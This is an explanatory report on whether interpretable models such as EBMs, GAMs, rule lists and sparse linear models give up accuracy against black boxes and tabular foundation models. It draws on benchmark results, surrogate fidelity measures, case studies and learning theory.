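# The trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in predictive models

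## What are accuracy, interpretability and fidelity, and why might they conflict?

A predictive model is a function that uses known facts about a case, called features, to predict something unknown, called the target, such as tomorrow's ozone level or whether a borrower will repay a loan. In supervised learning, an algorithm builds this function from past cases with recorded outcomes. People judge the model by its accuracy, which is how well its predictions match what happens, and its interpretability, which is roughly how well a person can follow how the model gets from features to prediction. Many statisticians and computer scientists have long believed that more of one means less of the other, but a group of researchers thinks this is wrong.

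A model's accuracy should be judged on new cases, because a flexible enough model can reproduce the cases it was fitted to (the training data), including their chance variations, and still fail on others. Modellers therefore hold back some cases as test data. In the 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency funded an attempt to predict Los Angeles ozone levels 12 hours ahead from more than 450 weather variables. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, recalls fitting the model to five years of records and testing it on the following two. The project failed because the model raised too many false alarms.

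Several measures of accuracy recur in this field. For a yes-or-no target the simplest is the error rate, the share of test cases that the model gets wrong. Many models return a score instead of a verdict, and for these researchers often use the AUC, the area under the ROC curve: the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Coin-flipping gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For a numerical target, squared error averages the squared gap between prediction and outcome, and its square root (RMSE) is in the target's own units. R² puts squared error on a common scale:

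R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the target from its mean)

An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing the average every time, and a negative value is worse than that.

A model with a good test score can still have a hidden flaw. The *Introduction* to Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning describes a classifier for telling wolves from dogs that relied on snow in the background. This flaw did not lower the test score, and people could find it only by examining how the classifier worked.

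### Models that people can read, and models that they cannot

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. A sparse linear model uses only a few features. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes one with five terms that estimates the risk of arrest within three years of release from prison. Four terms, which concern past arrests and release between the ages of 18 and 24, add one point each, and release at 40 or older subtracts one. A score of −1 means an estimated risk of 11.9%, and a score of 4 means 95.3%. An algorithm chose the terms and points from data.

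A rule list is a series of if-then statements that the user reads from the top until one applies. Rudin's example, also about rearrest, has three rules. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, then for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, then for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

A decision tree tests one feature of a case, and the result determines which test comes next, until the case reaches a leaf that holds the prediction. Breiman once built a tree to predict how long criminal cases in Colorado took to reach sentencing, and showed it to the state's judges. One branch separated off District N, where delays were longer. On the way out, Breiman heard one judge tell another that he had always known the people in District N were dragging their feet.

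The generalized additive model, or GAM, is more flexible than a linear model because it replaces each weight with a curve:

g(E[y]) = b + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_jk(x_j, x_k)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, b is a constant, and f_j is the curve for feature j. The optional last sum holds a few terms for pairs of features, to capture interactions in which the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. The link function g adapts the sum to different kinds of target; for a yes-or-no outcome, it usually converts a probability into log-odds. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, describe each curve as a lookup table. To make a prediction, the model looks up the value for each feature, adds the values and applies the inverse of g to the total. In their example, the plot shows the predicted probability climbing steeply between the ages of 20 and 50. A heatmap can show the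 two-dimensional pair terms, as *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) notes. Nori and colleagues' own version, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), builds its curves from many small trees, working on one feature at a time in rotation.

Trees become hard to read when a model combines many of them. A random forest grows 50 or 100 trees on altered copies of the data and combines their votes. Boosting grows trees in sequence, fitting each new one mainly to the cases that the earlier ones got wrong. An EBM also uses boosting, but it keeps each feature's contribution separate, while an ordinary boosted ensemble mixes features freely inside its trees. Neural networks pass the features through layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear step after each layer. Even a small network can be practically impossible to read. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fits one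 to a curve with a single input, and its two layers of 64 units contain more than 4,000 adjustable numbers.

Such models are black boxes because they are too complex to follow. Rudin also counts secret models as black boxes. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, seems to be a black box only because it is secret. Its documentation suggests that people could follow the model if its owner published it.

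### Three senses of "interpretable"

This report has not yet defined "readable", and the literature has never agreed on a definition. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that interpretability "has no formal technical meaning" and separated three ideas that people conflate.

The strictest form of transparency is simulatability, which means that a person can work through the whole calculation by hand from the inputs in reasonable time. Rudin's three rules easily meet this standard. Decomposability requires only that each part (an input, a weight, a curve) makes sense by itself. A GAM with 40 curves qualifies, even though computing its predictions by hand would be tedious. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear regression arrives at a single best solution, but they have had no comparable guarantee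 for deep networks.

Models in the same family can differ in how interpretable they are. Lipton points out that a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even in a decomposable model, a part that looks meaningful can mislead. For example, in a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

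Researchers sort the senses of interpretability differently. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats them as nested levels, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, instead give each model family one main label: decision trees are simulatable, linear models and EBMs are decomposable, and nearest-neighbour methods (which predict from the most similar past cases) are algorithmically transparent.

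Interpretability is even harder to measure. The chapter *Interpretability* in Molnar's textbook gives one informal definition, the degree to which a person can consistently predict the model's result, which suggests a possible experiment. But *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports that there is no standard protocol. It counted correct answers to multiple-choice questions about formulas, whereas an earlier study measured how far people's estimates fell from a linear model's output. Most large comparisons involve no human subjects. Billa and colleagues instead use the size of a tree or the number of terms in a linear model as a proxy for interpretability, and they accept that these counts do not allow a fair comparison between model families.

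In *ML interpretability*, Räz (2024) argues that people understand linear models and trees in different ways, which may be a deeper reason for the lack of a common scale. In a linear model, the same change in a feature has the same effect everywhere, so understanding the model at one point means understanding all of it. This is not true of a tree. The kind of data matters too. Using few terms usually makes a model of patient records easier to understand, but, as Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) remark in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, hardly anyone would find an image classifier easier to understand because it used only a few pixels. Since interpretability, unlike accuracy, mostly can't be expressed as a number, readers have reason to be wary of any graph that plots one smoothly against the other. Rudin singles out a well-known chart of this sort from DARPA, the US defence research agency.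 The chart had no units on its axes and was not based on data.

### Three routes, and where fidelity comes in

Someone who wants both a good prediction and some insight into it has three options. The first is to train an interpretable model on the data and use it. The second is to train a black box, keep it, and fit a surrogate, which is a tree or linear model trained to reproduce the black box's outputs on a set of inputs instead of the real outcomes. The third is to keep the black box and compute feature attributions, which are scores for how much each input contributed. Breiman's random forests came with an early version, which shuffles one feature's values across cases and records how much the error rises. Attributions may cover the whole model or a single prediction, but nobody can use them to predict a new case.

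On the first route any cost of readability falls on accuracy. On the other two the black box still makes the predictions, so its accuracy stays where it was, and the risk is that the explanation is wrong. For surrogates the measure of that risk is fidelity, the agreement between the surrogate's outputs and the black box's. With f for the black box and g for the surrogate, it is an R² with f in the place of the real outcomes:

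fidelity = 1 − Σ (g(x) − f(x))² / Σ (f(x) − mean of f)²

*Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists other measures of fidelity, including rates of agreement, squared error and correlation. None of them uses the real outcome, so a surrogate can have high fidelity to a model that is badly wrong.

Eshbaugh's experiments measure the difference. Each trains a neural network on data and a linear surrogate on the network. A higher R² is better, as is a lower RMSE.

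| Data | Fidelity of surrogate to network | Accuracy of network | Accuracy of surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical insurance costs | 0.92 | R² 0.87 | R² 0.67 |
| Synthetic wavy curve | −0.01 | R² 0.98 | R² −0.01 |
| California housing, middle 80% of incomes | about 0.65 | RMSE 0.52 | RMSE 0.72 |
| California housing, top 10% of incomes | about 0.65 | RMSE 0.93 | RMSE 0.84 |

The housing rows are the clearest example. Eshbaugh trained the network only on the middle band of incomes, and it predicted poorly for the richest tenth. There, the surrogate became more accurate than the network, although its fidelity to the network had not changed.

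The insurance row is more surprising, because a linear regression fitted directly to the data reached 0.78, while the linear surrogate reached only 0.67. If a network's errors contain no linear trend, a linear surrogate and a linear regression fitted to the same cases are identical. The gap would therefore mean that a linear trend makes up about 0.11 of the 0.13 that the network left unexplained. That is an oddly simple mistake for a network, and Eshbaugh gives no error bars for this case, so the size of the gap may depend a good deal on how this one network was trained. The direction is believable, though, because a surrogate inherits the black box's mistakes. For that reason, Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, insists on assessing fidelity and real-world accuracy separately.

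Fidelity also depends on where it is measured. Burger studied local surrogates, which imitate a black box only in the neighbourhood of the one case they are meant to explain. The average squared disagreement between surrogate and black box was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 close to the case itself.

Two models can agree on outputs for different reasons. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) distinguishes agreement on predictions from agreement on which inputs drive them, and warns that the first can be high while the second is low. The news organisation ProPublica, for example, fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in the fitted model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in such data, so the fitted model could rely on race even if COMPAS never used it.

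### The dispute

Accuracy and interpretability might conflict because an interpretable model is chosen from a restricted set, and the best model in a small set cannot fit the training data better than the best model in a larger set that includes the small one. Rudin writes the restriction into the objective, which is to minimise the share of misclassified training cases plus λ times the size of the model. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it cuts the training error by at least one percentage point. On new cases, however, the larger set may lose its advantage, because some of what its best model fitted in the training data was noise.

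Breiman thought that accuracy and interpretability conflict in practice. "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods," he wrote in 2001. He graded single trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and random forests F and A+. In ten comparisons he used as evidence, the benefit of a forest over a single tree varied. A forest cut the error rate from 12.4% to 3.4% in recognising letters, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on diabetes records. Breiman still held that the aim was reliable information about how inputs relate to outcomes, and that an accurate black box, properly analysed, could provide more of it than a simple model that predicted badly.

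Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy must be traded for interpretability, at least for tabular data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Performance improved much more when the researchers examined the models, found errors in the data and started again, which would have been harder with a black box. Rudin also reports that the three-rule list above is about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A surrogate model built to explain a black box would make the original unnecessary if it had perfect fidelity, and one that agrees with the black box 90% of the time misrepresents it in the other 10% of cases.

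The two sides sometimes have different models in mind. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, suggests that by "simple" Breiman meant linear models and the trees that a 1984 algorithm could find one branch at a time. Rudin includes any model that fits on a sheet of paper, such as GAMs and trees that modern computers optimise as a whole. Rudin and colleagues accept that extreme sparsity nearly always reduces accuracy, but they deny that a model has to be that small for a person to understand it.

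## How much accuracy do interpretable models give up on tabular data?

When Breiman wrote in 2001, few interpretable models could compete with a random forest. Better ones exist now, and the main candidate for tabular data is the explainable boosting machine (EBM). Much of the recent evidence on how much accuracy interpretable models give up comes from comparing EBMs and similar generalized additive models (GAMs) with black-box models.

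### How an EBM learns its curves and pair terms

An EBM starts by predicting the same value for every training case, such as the average outcome. The algorithm computes the residuals, which are the gaps between the outcomes and the current predictions, and fits a tree with only a few leaves to them, using only the first feature. It shrinks the tree's output to a small fraction, such as a hundredth, and the result becomes the first piece of the curve for that feature. Then it updates the residuals, fits a small tree on the second feature, and continues through the remaining features. It repeats this cycle, often thousands of times, until the error on some held-back training cases stops falling.

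Because the steps are tiny and every feature is used in turn, the order of the features matters little. Two features that carry the same information share the effect, although the split can change from one fit to the next. Each tree for age uses only age, so the age trees add up to a single staircase-shaped curve.

A model that adds up separate curves for single features cannot express an interaction between them. In an invented example, a bike-hire scheme rents out 400 bikes an hour on working days and 100 on weekends at 8 am, but 200 on working days and 300 on weekends at 1 pm. All four situations are equally common. The average is 250 at both times, so the curve for the hour is flat. Working days average 300 and weekends 200, so the model predicts those averages at either hour and is wrong by 100 every time. More training cycles will not help, because the errors average zero within each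 hour and within each kind of day.

This is why an EBM has a second stage, in which the algorithm freezes the curves and looks for pairs of features that explain the residuals. Thirty features make 435 pairs, which is a lot to fit properly, so *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) introduced a quick screening test called FAST. For each pair, FAST cuts each feature once, which gives four boxes, and predicts the average residual in each box. It scores the pair by how much the best cuts reduce the squared error. In the bike example, the residuals in the four boxes are +100, −100, −100 and +100, so the pair of hour and day removes the whole error. The algorithm keeps the highest-scoring pairs and boosts again, now with small trees that may use both features of a pair.

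The second stage makes a large difference on real bike-sharing data. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, fitted EBMs to 17,379 records and got an RMSE of 99.8 without pair terms and 49.4 with them. But the model with pair terms takes much longer to read. By default the software allows five pair terms for every feature, so a model with 13 features can have 65 heatmaps as well as its 13 curves.

### Comparisons with black boxes, and between interpretable models

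*The Non-linear Nature of the Cost of Comprehensibility* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2022) compared black boxes with comprehensible models on 90 classification datasets. Black boxes were more accurate on 69% of them. The difference was small in most of those cases but very large in a few, a pattern that an average would hide. A modeller who picks a readable model without trying a black box will usually lose little accuracy, but can't know whether their dataset is one of the exceptions.

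*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of GAM with linear models, decision trees and five black boxes, including random forests and the popular boosted-tree methods XGBoost and CatBoost. The comparison used ten regression and ten classification datasets. The GAMs were competitive with the black boxes, and the team concluded that there is no strict trade-off on tabular data. Three of the six researchers had helped develop IGANN, a GAM built from neural networks that did well in the comparison, so it is useful that others have since tested the same models. The team also scored the models' interpretability using six properties, such as sparsity and smoothness. Billa and colleagues point out that this scoring put decision trees near the bottom, which few people who use them would accept.

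Koike's experiments are smaller but show where the differences arise. They cover six datasets, and both EBM and XGBoost ran with default settings. The RMSEs on the three regression tasks were:

| Data | Linear regression | EBM without pairs | EBM with pairs | BAM | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 0.728 | 0.550 | 0.462 | 0.589 | 0.469 |
| Bike sharing | 141.9 | 99.8 | 49.4 | 66.0 | 40.6 |
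| White wine quality | 0.755 | 0.698 | 0.667 | 0.721 | 0.633 |

The EBM with pair terms matched XGBoost on housing but did worse on bikes and wine. On the three classification tasks it did at least as well as XGBoost (an AUC of 0.929 against 0.928 on one that predicts income, for example), and even plain logistic regression was never more than about 0.02 behind. Careful tuning might have helped XGBoost more than the EBM, so these figures probably overstate somewhat how well the EBM compares.

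The BAM column belongs to Koike's own proposal, the bivariate additive model. Koike's complaint about EBMs is that a curve can be visible without being intelligible. Their curves and heatmaps often have jagged edges and sudden dips, and a domain expert cannot easily say whether such a shape makes sense. A BAM permits only one shape, a single smooth hill or valley over two features. In its symmetric form each term is

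f(z) = a · exp(−½ (z − b)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − b))

where z holds the values of the two features, b is the position of the peak, a is its height (negative for a valley), and C sets the width and tilt. The full version lets the slopes differ on opposite sides of the peak. Training also chooses which two features each hill uses.

Koike used three such terms to model who survived the sinking of the Titanic. One hill raises the odds for women in first class, a valley lowers them for adults in the lower classes, and a third term raises them for women who travelled without siblings or a spouse. For one passenger, the constant and the three terms were −0.010, 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097. They sum to −1.92 in log-odds, or a survival chance of about 13%, and nearly all of that sum comes from the valley. The models in the table have 15 terms. On bikes, 15 hills beat an EBM without pair terms by a wide margin, because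 hills can represent interactions, but they are well behind an EBM with them. Koike also found that accuracy generally rose with the number of hills. Even among readable models, then, there is a trade-off between accuracy and the number and complexity of the pictures that somebody has to inspect.

Billa and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, but only of interpretable models. They tested nine regression methods on 137 datasets and seven classification methods on 79. They used half of each dataset for training, a quarter for tuning and a quarter for testing, with up to 50 rounds of tuning, and limited decision trees to a depth of six to keep them readable. Because the study included no black boxes, its results can help in choosing among interpretable models but don't show how much accuracy those models give up.

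For regression, Billa and colleagues found a clear order: EBMs came first, followed by symbolic regression, IGANN and a sparse polynomial model as a group, then ordinary linear models, decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits the data. Its raw scores did not differ significantly from those of EBMs, which is impressive for single formulas. It fell behind on datasets with many cases, where its formulas stayed short. Longer searches did not help, so Billa and colleagues attribute this to the method's built-in preference for short formulas.

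The classification results showed no such order. EBMs were slightly ahead and naive Bayes, an old method, was clearly behind, but the other five overlapped. Billa and colleagues also could not predict which method would suit which dataset. They trained another model to predict how hard a dataset would be for the interpretable methods from properties such as its size and linearity. This model reached an R² of 0.64 for regression but only 0.28 for classification. Someone with a classification problem therefore has to try several interpretable models.

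The choice of settings can change which model performs better. An earlier study by IGANN's developers found that it outperformed EBMs on many small datasets. Billa and colleagues attribute the reversal to the earlier study's setting the number of pair terms in the EBM to zero. Some readable models lose little accuracy but need more computing time. An algorithm that searches for the best small tree as a whole took about a hundred times longer than the usual branch-by-branch method, but its trees were much smaller and only slightly less accurate.

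### Where things stand in late 2026

The most informative current comparison is *TabArena*, a public benchmark that its maintainers keep updating. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) went through 1,053 datasets from earlier studies by hand and kept 51, each with 500 to 250,000 training cases. They removed duplicates, artificial data, tasks with no practical use, and data that leaked the answer. For most models, they tried the default settings and 200 random alternatives. The strongest version of a model is usually "tuned and ensembled", meaning it averages the predictions from several good settings.

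By October 2026 the leaderboard had 99 entries. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, print it in full, in a report on a model of their own that came 11th. These are some of the entries, all tuned and ensembled except for the first, which needs no tuning:

| Entry | Elo, all 51 datasets | Improvability, all 51 | Elo, 38 classification | Elo, 13 regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (tabular foundation model) | 1957 | 4.4% | 1920 | 2395 |
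| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1400 | 16.7% | 1400 | 1521 |
| EBM | 1254 | 20.6% | 1302 | 1150 |
| Random forest | 1173 | 22.7% | 1185 | 1183 |
| Linear models | 988 | 33.8% | 1070 | 435 |

Elo is a rating system from chess. Here a "game" is a dataset, and the model with the lower error wins it. The ratings translate into win rates:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

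CatBoost is 146 points above the EBM, so it should win on about 70% of datasets. The EBM should beat a linear model on 82% and a random forest on 61%. The random forest was the black box to which Breiman gave an A+ for prediction, but the interpretable EBM now leads it by more than 100 points on the classification datasets and is about level with it on the regression datasets.

The EBM does badly against the leader, Kumo-Tabular, which is 703 points ahead and should therefore win on 98% of datasets. Kumo-Tabular is a tabular foundation model, a network pretrained on a great many tables. Given all the training cases for a new problem together with a new case, such a model predicts the answer without any retraining. Kumo-Tabular, which Cheng and colleagues built, has about 29 million adjustable numbers, and each prediction can draw on every training case at once, so nobody can follow it the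 way one can follow an EBM. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), foundation models have displaced boosted trees as the strongest predictors on standard benchmarks of small and medium size. Prior Labs sells such models, but the leaderboard supports this claim. Foundation models fill the top ten places, and the best boosted-tree entry is 25th.

Win rates leave out the size of the victory. A model that is better by a hair on every dataset would have a perfect record. For this Erickson and colleagues introduced improvability, the percentage by which the best entry on a dataset cuts the error of the entry in question, averaged over datasets:

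improvability = (error − lowest error of any entry) / error × 100%

For yes-or-no targets the error is 1 − AUC. On a typical dataset where the EBM has an AUC of 0.900, and so an error of 0.100, the best entry would cut the error by 20.6% to 0.079, which is an AUC of 0.921. Applying the table's other averages to that result gives AUCs of about 0.917 for Kumo-Tabular, 0.905 for CatBoost and 0.880 for a linear model. CatBoost would then beat the EBM by half a point of AUC, and the foundation model Kumo-Tabular would beat it by nearly two points. This calculation is rough because it treats averages over different datasets as if they all applied to one.

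Two points could matter a lot in a hospital that ranks thousands of patients a day, but they would be indistinguishable from noise in a small pilot study. The measure is also strict, because it compares each model with the best of 99 entries on each dataset. The best result is partly luck, so even an ideal model would score a little above zero.

The EBM in the table is also harder to read than the kind people have in mind when they call EBMs interpretable, because it is an average of several EBMs. The average is still a sum of curves if the software averages their scores, but not if it averages their probabilities, and in either case it includes the pair terms of every member. An EBM with a single set of tuned settings has an Elo of 1220, and one with the default settings has 1192. These lower figures are the relevant ones for readers who want a single EBM they can print out.

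### Has the gap grown?

In the original TabArena results of 2025, the tuned and ensembled EBM had an Elo of 1292, compared with 1489 for CatBoost and 1569 for the leader, a neural network named RealMLP. The leader's advantage over the EBM has since grown from 277 points to 703, which raises its win rate against the EBM from 83% to 98%. CatBoost's advantage has shrunk from 197 points to 146.

The Elo ratings don't show that EBMs have improved. They depend on which models are compared, and many new models have joined the original 16, so small changes in the relative ratings of two old models mean little. The EBM's improvability rose from 14.4% to 20.6% and CatBoost's from 7.6% to 16.7%, as would be expected if neither model had changed while the best error on each dataset fell. Choosing an EBM over boosted trees gives up about as much accuracy as before. Choosing an EBM over the best available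 model gives up considerably more than it did a year and a half ago, and a modeller who stays with CatBoost now gives up most of that accuracy too, without getting a readable model. Some researchers have started to use foundation models to improve GAMs, which might recover part of the loss.

The loss in accuracy varies across datasets. In 2025, some version of the EBM had the lowest error on two of the 51 datasets. The type of target makes a larger difference. CatBoost leads the EBM by 98 points on the classification datasets (a 64% win rate) and by 371 points on the regression datasets (89%). For regression, the error is the RMSE, and the EBM's improvability is 16.4%. If the EBM has an R² of 0.80 on some problem, an RMSE 16.4% lower corresponds to an R² of 0.86, and CatBoost would be at about 0.83.

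This agrees with Billa and colleagues, who found that the choice of method mattered much more for regression than for classification. The direction of the difference is believable, but its size is uncertain because TabArena has only 13 regression datasets and the error bar on the EBM's regression rating extends 190 points below the estimate.

### Is accuracy on held-out data the right yardstick?

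Defenders of interpretable models can accept all these figures and still object that test-set accuracy is the wrong measure. A test set drawn at random from the same records as the training data has the same quirks and errors, so a model that exploits them scores well but may fail, or do harm, once people act on its predictions. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives the best-known example.

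In the 1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network did best, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. Another team member had trained a system that learned readable rules from the same data, and one rule linked asthma to a lower risk of death. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the asthma patients in the data did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment there was so effective. A hospital that used the prediction to send such patients home would have deprived them of that treatment.

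The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients. It had probably learned the asthma pattern too. They could have corrected for that, but they worried that it might have learned similar patterns that no readable rule had revealed.

Testing the model on held-out data would not have revealed the problem, because the asthma patients in the test set had also gone to intensive care. A model that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma was therefore more accurate on that set than one that did not. The hospital needed to know who would die without the usual care, but the data recorded who died with it. Removing the pattern makes the model safer but slightly lowers its test score.

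Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a GAM with pairwise terms, the direct forerunner of today's EBM. Its plots showed the asthma effect, and a doctor could delete or redraw that term without changing the others. The model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest.

The case supports the objection only in part. It shows that a model can be accurate on held-out data and still be unsafe, and that a readable model can expose the problem. But it does not establish that readability is worth a loss of accuracy, because by 2015 the readable model was at least as accurate as the black box. A feature attribution might also have revealed that the network treated asthma as protective, if someone had thought to check it. The discovery depended on doctors who already knew that asthma is dangerous. In a field where nobody knows what the curve should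 look like, people may mistake a false pattern in a plot for a finding. Deleting a term does not always remove the problem, because features that correlate with asthma can carry some of the same effect.

A related objection is that TabArena fixes the data in advance, whereas in Rudin's power-grid project, repairing the data helped more than changing the algorithm. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that work on the features could improve the predictions and change the ranking of the models. If readable models help people find better features, a benchmark on fixed data will overstate how much accuracy they give up, though we can't tell from these results by how much. Other models could also benefit from the repairs, since a team could find the faults with an EBM, repair the data, and then train a foundation model on it.

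### When the new cases differ from the old ones

A more testable form of the objection is that simple models lose less accuracy when conditions change. TabArena cannot settle this, because Erickson and colleagues deliberately left out data for which a random split would be unrealistic, such as records used to predict the future from the past. Three other sets of results bear on the question.

Billa and colleagues deliberately built test sets that differ from the training data. For regression, they held out one quarter of the range of outcomes at a time, so a model of house prices might train on the cheaper three quarters of the houses and be tested on the most expensive ones. For classification, they changed the share of positive cases by up to a factor of two. EBMs, symbolic regression and IGANN still ranked highest for regression, while decision trees and the sparse polynomial model fell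 in the ranking. Linear models with a penalty on large weights held up comparatively well. For classification, the methods were as hard to tell apart as before. A model's form therefore affects how it copes with change, but readability doesn't guarantee that it copes well, since decision trees are the textbook example of a readable model. This comparison also included no black-box models.

*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) did include one, under the usual name for a GAM with pair terms, GA2M. Its version uses splines, which are smooth curves that pass through a series of adjustable points, instead of small trees. On random splits of 300 datasets, the untuned GA2M ranked 11th of 29 models for regression and 7th of 32 for classification. The paper then tested how well models predict across gaps in the data. A search algorithm picked a connected region in the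 middle of a dataset and moved every case inside it to the test set, adjusting the region to make those cases as hard as possible for a simple model trained on the rest. The GA2M was tested on these cases alongside LightGBM, a black box made of boosted trees.

On 18 of the 22 datasets in the final comparison, the GA2M lost less R² than LightGBM from the ordinary test to the hard one. Its loss was smaller by 0.25 on average (95% interval 0.05 to 0.49), but two datasets account for much of that average. On one of them, a small set of laptop prices, R² fell by 2.7 for LightGBM and by 0.6 for the GA2M. The median difference, about 0.12, is a better guide to what one might expect on a new problem.

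The spline model's advantage seems real, but it may come more from smoothness than from readability. A tree predicts a constant value within each of its regions, so across a gap in the data its prediction stays flat and then jumps, while a spline's prediction follows a curve. EBMs are built from trees and have the same flat steps, so the result may not apply to them. The spline model also includes a surface for every pair of features, which makes 190 surfaces for 20 features, and few people would inspect them all. Some of its curves had pronounced bends where there were no data. The comparison also measures only how much accuracy each model lost, so a model that started with lower accuracy could lose less and still be less accurate at the end.

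Both studies created their shifts artificially. BeyondArena, a newer benchmark whose results Cheng and colleagues also report, has 142 datasets, and in some of them the test cases come from later dates or different groups than the training cases. It includes no EBM or other GAM, so its only fully readable models are linear. Judging by their ratings, tuned and ensembled XGBoost should beat its linear counterpart on 89% of datasets in TabArena and 76% in BeyondArena. This difference is only weak evidence that complex models lose some of their advantage under realistic shifts, because the two benchmarks also differ in the size and kind of their datasets, and many BeyondArena datasets still have random splits. Linear models still rank near the bottom on BeyondArena, and foundation models again rank at the top.

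## Why can a simple model match a complex one on some problems and not on others?

Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou found that a readable model usually loses little accuracy but occasionally loses a lot. Learning theory offers reasons for both results, based on the amount of data, the noise in the outcomes, and the kinds of pattern a readable model can express.

### What a restriction costs and what it saves

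Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, avoid defining interpretability. They suppose that somebody has already gone through a class of models, H, and marked some of them as interpretable. A learner then picks the model with the fewest training errors, either from all of H or from the marked subset. The error rate of the chosen model on new cases is the sum of two parts:

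error = (lowest error of any model in the class) + (extra error of the model chosen)

The approximation error is the lowest error that any model in the class can achieve, and restricting the class can never reduce it. The estimation error is the chosen model's error beyond that minimum. It arises because the model is chosen using only a sample, and it may have done well on that sample by chance. Restricting the class often reduces the estimation error because a smaller class has fewer models that do well by chance.

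In an invented example, the best model in H has an error of 10%, and the best model in its interpretable subset has an error of 12%. With 500 training cases, the model learned from all of H might have an error 5 points above the best in H, while the one learned from the subset might be only 1 point above the best there. The interpretable model is then more accurate, with an error of 13% compared with 15%. With 50,000 cases, these gaps might shrink to 0.3 and 0.1 points, making the interpretable model less accurate, with an error of 12.1% compared with 10.3%. Restricting the choice to interpretable models can therefore reduce or increase the error, depending on how much data there is.

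The amount of data needed depends on how flexible H is. A standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that a class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with 20 features, it is 21. The estimation error is at most on the order of √(VC dimension / number of cases), so once the cases far outnumber the VC dimension of H, only the difference in approximation error matters. Complex models often do much better than this worst-case bound, so an interpretable model may gain less from its small class than the formula suggests.

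A small class can also lose its advantage when the complex class, H, contains a nearly perfect model. The estimation error of H can then shrink like C/m instead of √(C/m), where C is the capacity of the class and m is the number of cases. Suppose H has a capacity of 100 and a nearly perfect model, while the interpretable subset has a capacity of 10 and no such model. Ignoring constants, the estimation error with 1,000 cases is 100/1,000 = 0.1 for H and √(10/1,000) = 0.1 for the subset. With 10,000 cases, the errors are 0.01 and about 0.03, so H has the smaller estimation error as well as the more accurate best model.

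Sometimes a good interpretable model exists but is too hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a formula such as "(old and diabetic) or (smoker and inactive) or (feverish and not vaccinated)". If a widely held conjecture in computer science is true, no efficient algorithm can reliably find a formula of this form that fits the data perfectly, even when one exists. It is easy to find a model in a larger class, where each model is a long list of either-or conditions that must all hold. But with 20 features, the list is drawn from up to 40³ = 64,000 conditions, and few people could read the result.

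Breiman gave trees a low grade for accuracy, but good trees are hard to find. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that the branch-by-branch algorithm of 1984 rarely finds any of the near-best small trees for a dataset. A tree's poor score may therefore reflect the algorithm's failure to find a better tree rather than a limit on how accurate trees can be.

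Dziugaite and colleagues' framework requires someone to decide, without looking at the training data, which models count as interpretable. Modellers often break this condition by fitting a model, looking at its curves and keeping it if the curves make sense. The framework's guarantees do not cover a model chosen this way.

### Why many good models make a simple one likely

*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) describes the trade-off as the situation in which no accurate model is interpretable. This raises the question of how many accurate models there are. Breiman noticed that very different models often have almost the same error, and named this the Rashomon effect after Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four people describe the same crime differently.

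Rudin and colleagues compared seven kinds of model on loan data that the credit-scoring company FICO released for a competition on explaining black boxes. Test accuracies ranged from 69.7% to 73.8%, with a spread of about two points across test sets. Logistic regression scored 73.1%, an eight-layer neural network 72.2%, and a single tree with seven leaves about 72%. The models also relied on different features. Scrambling one external risk score raised the loss of the boosted trees by 18%, but that of a small additive model by only 1%.

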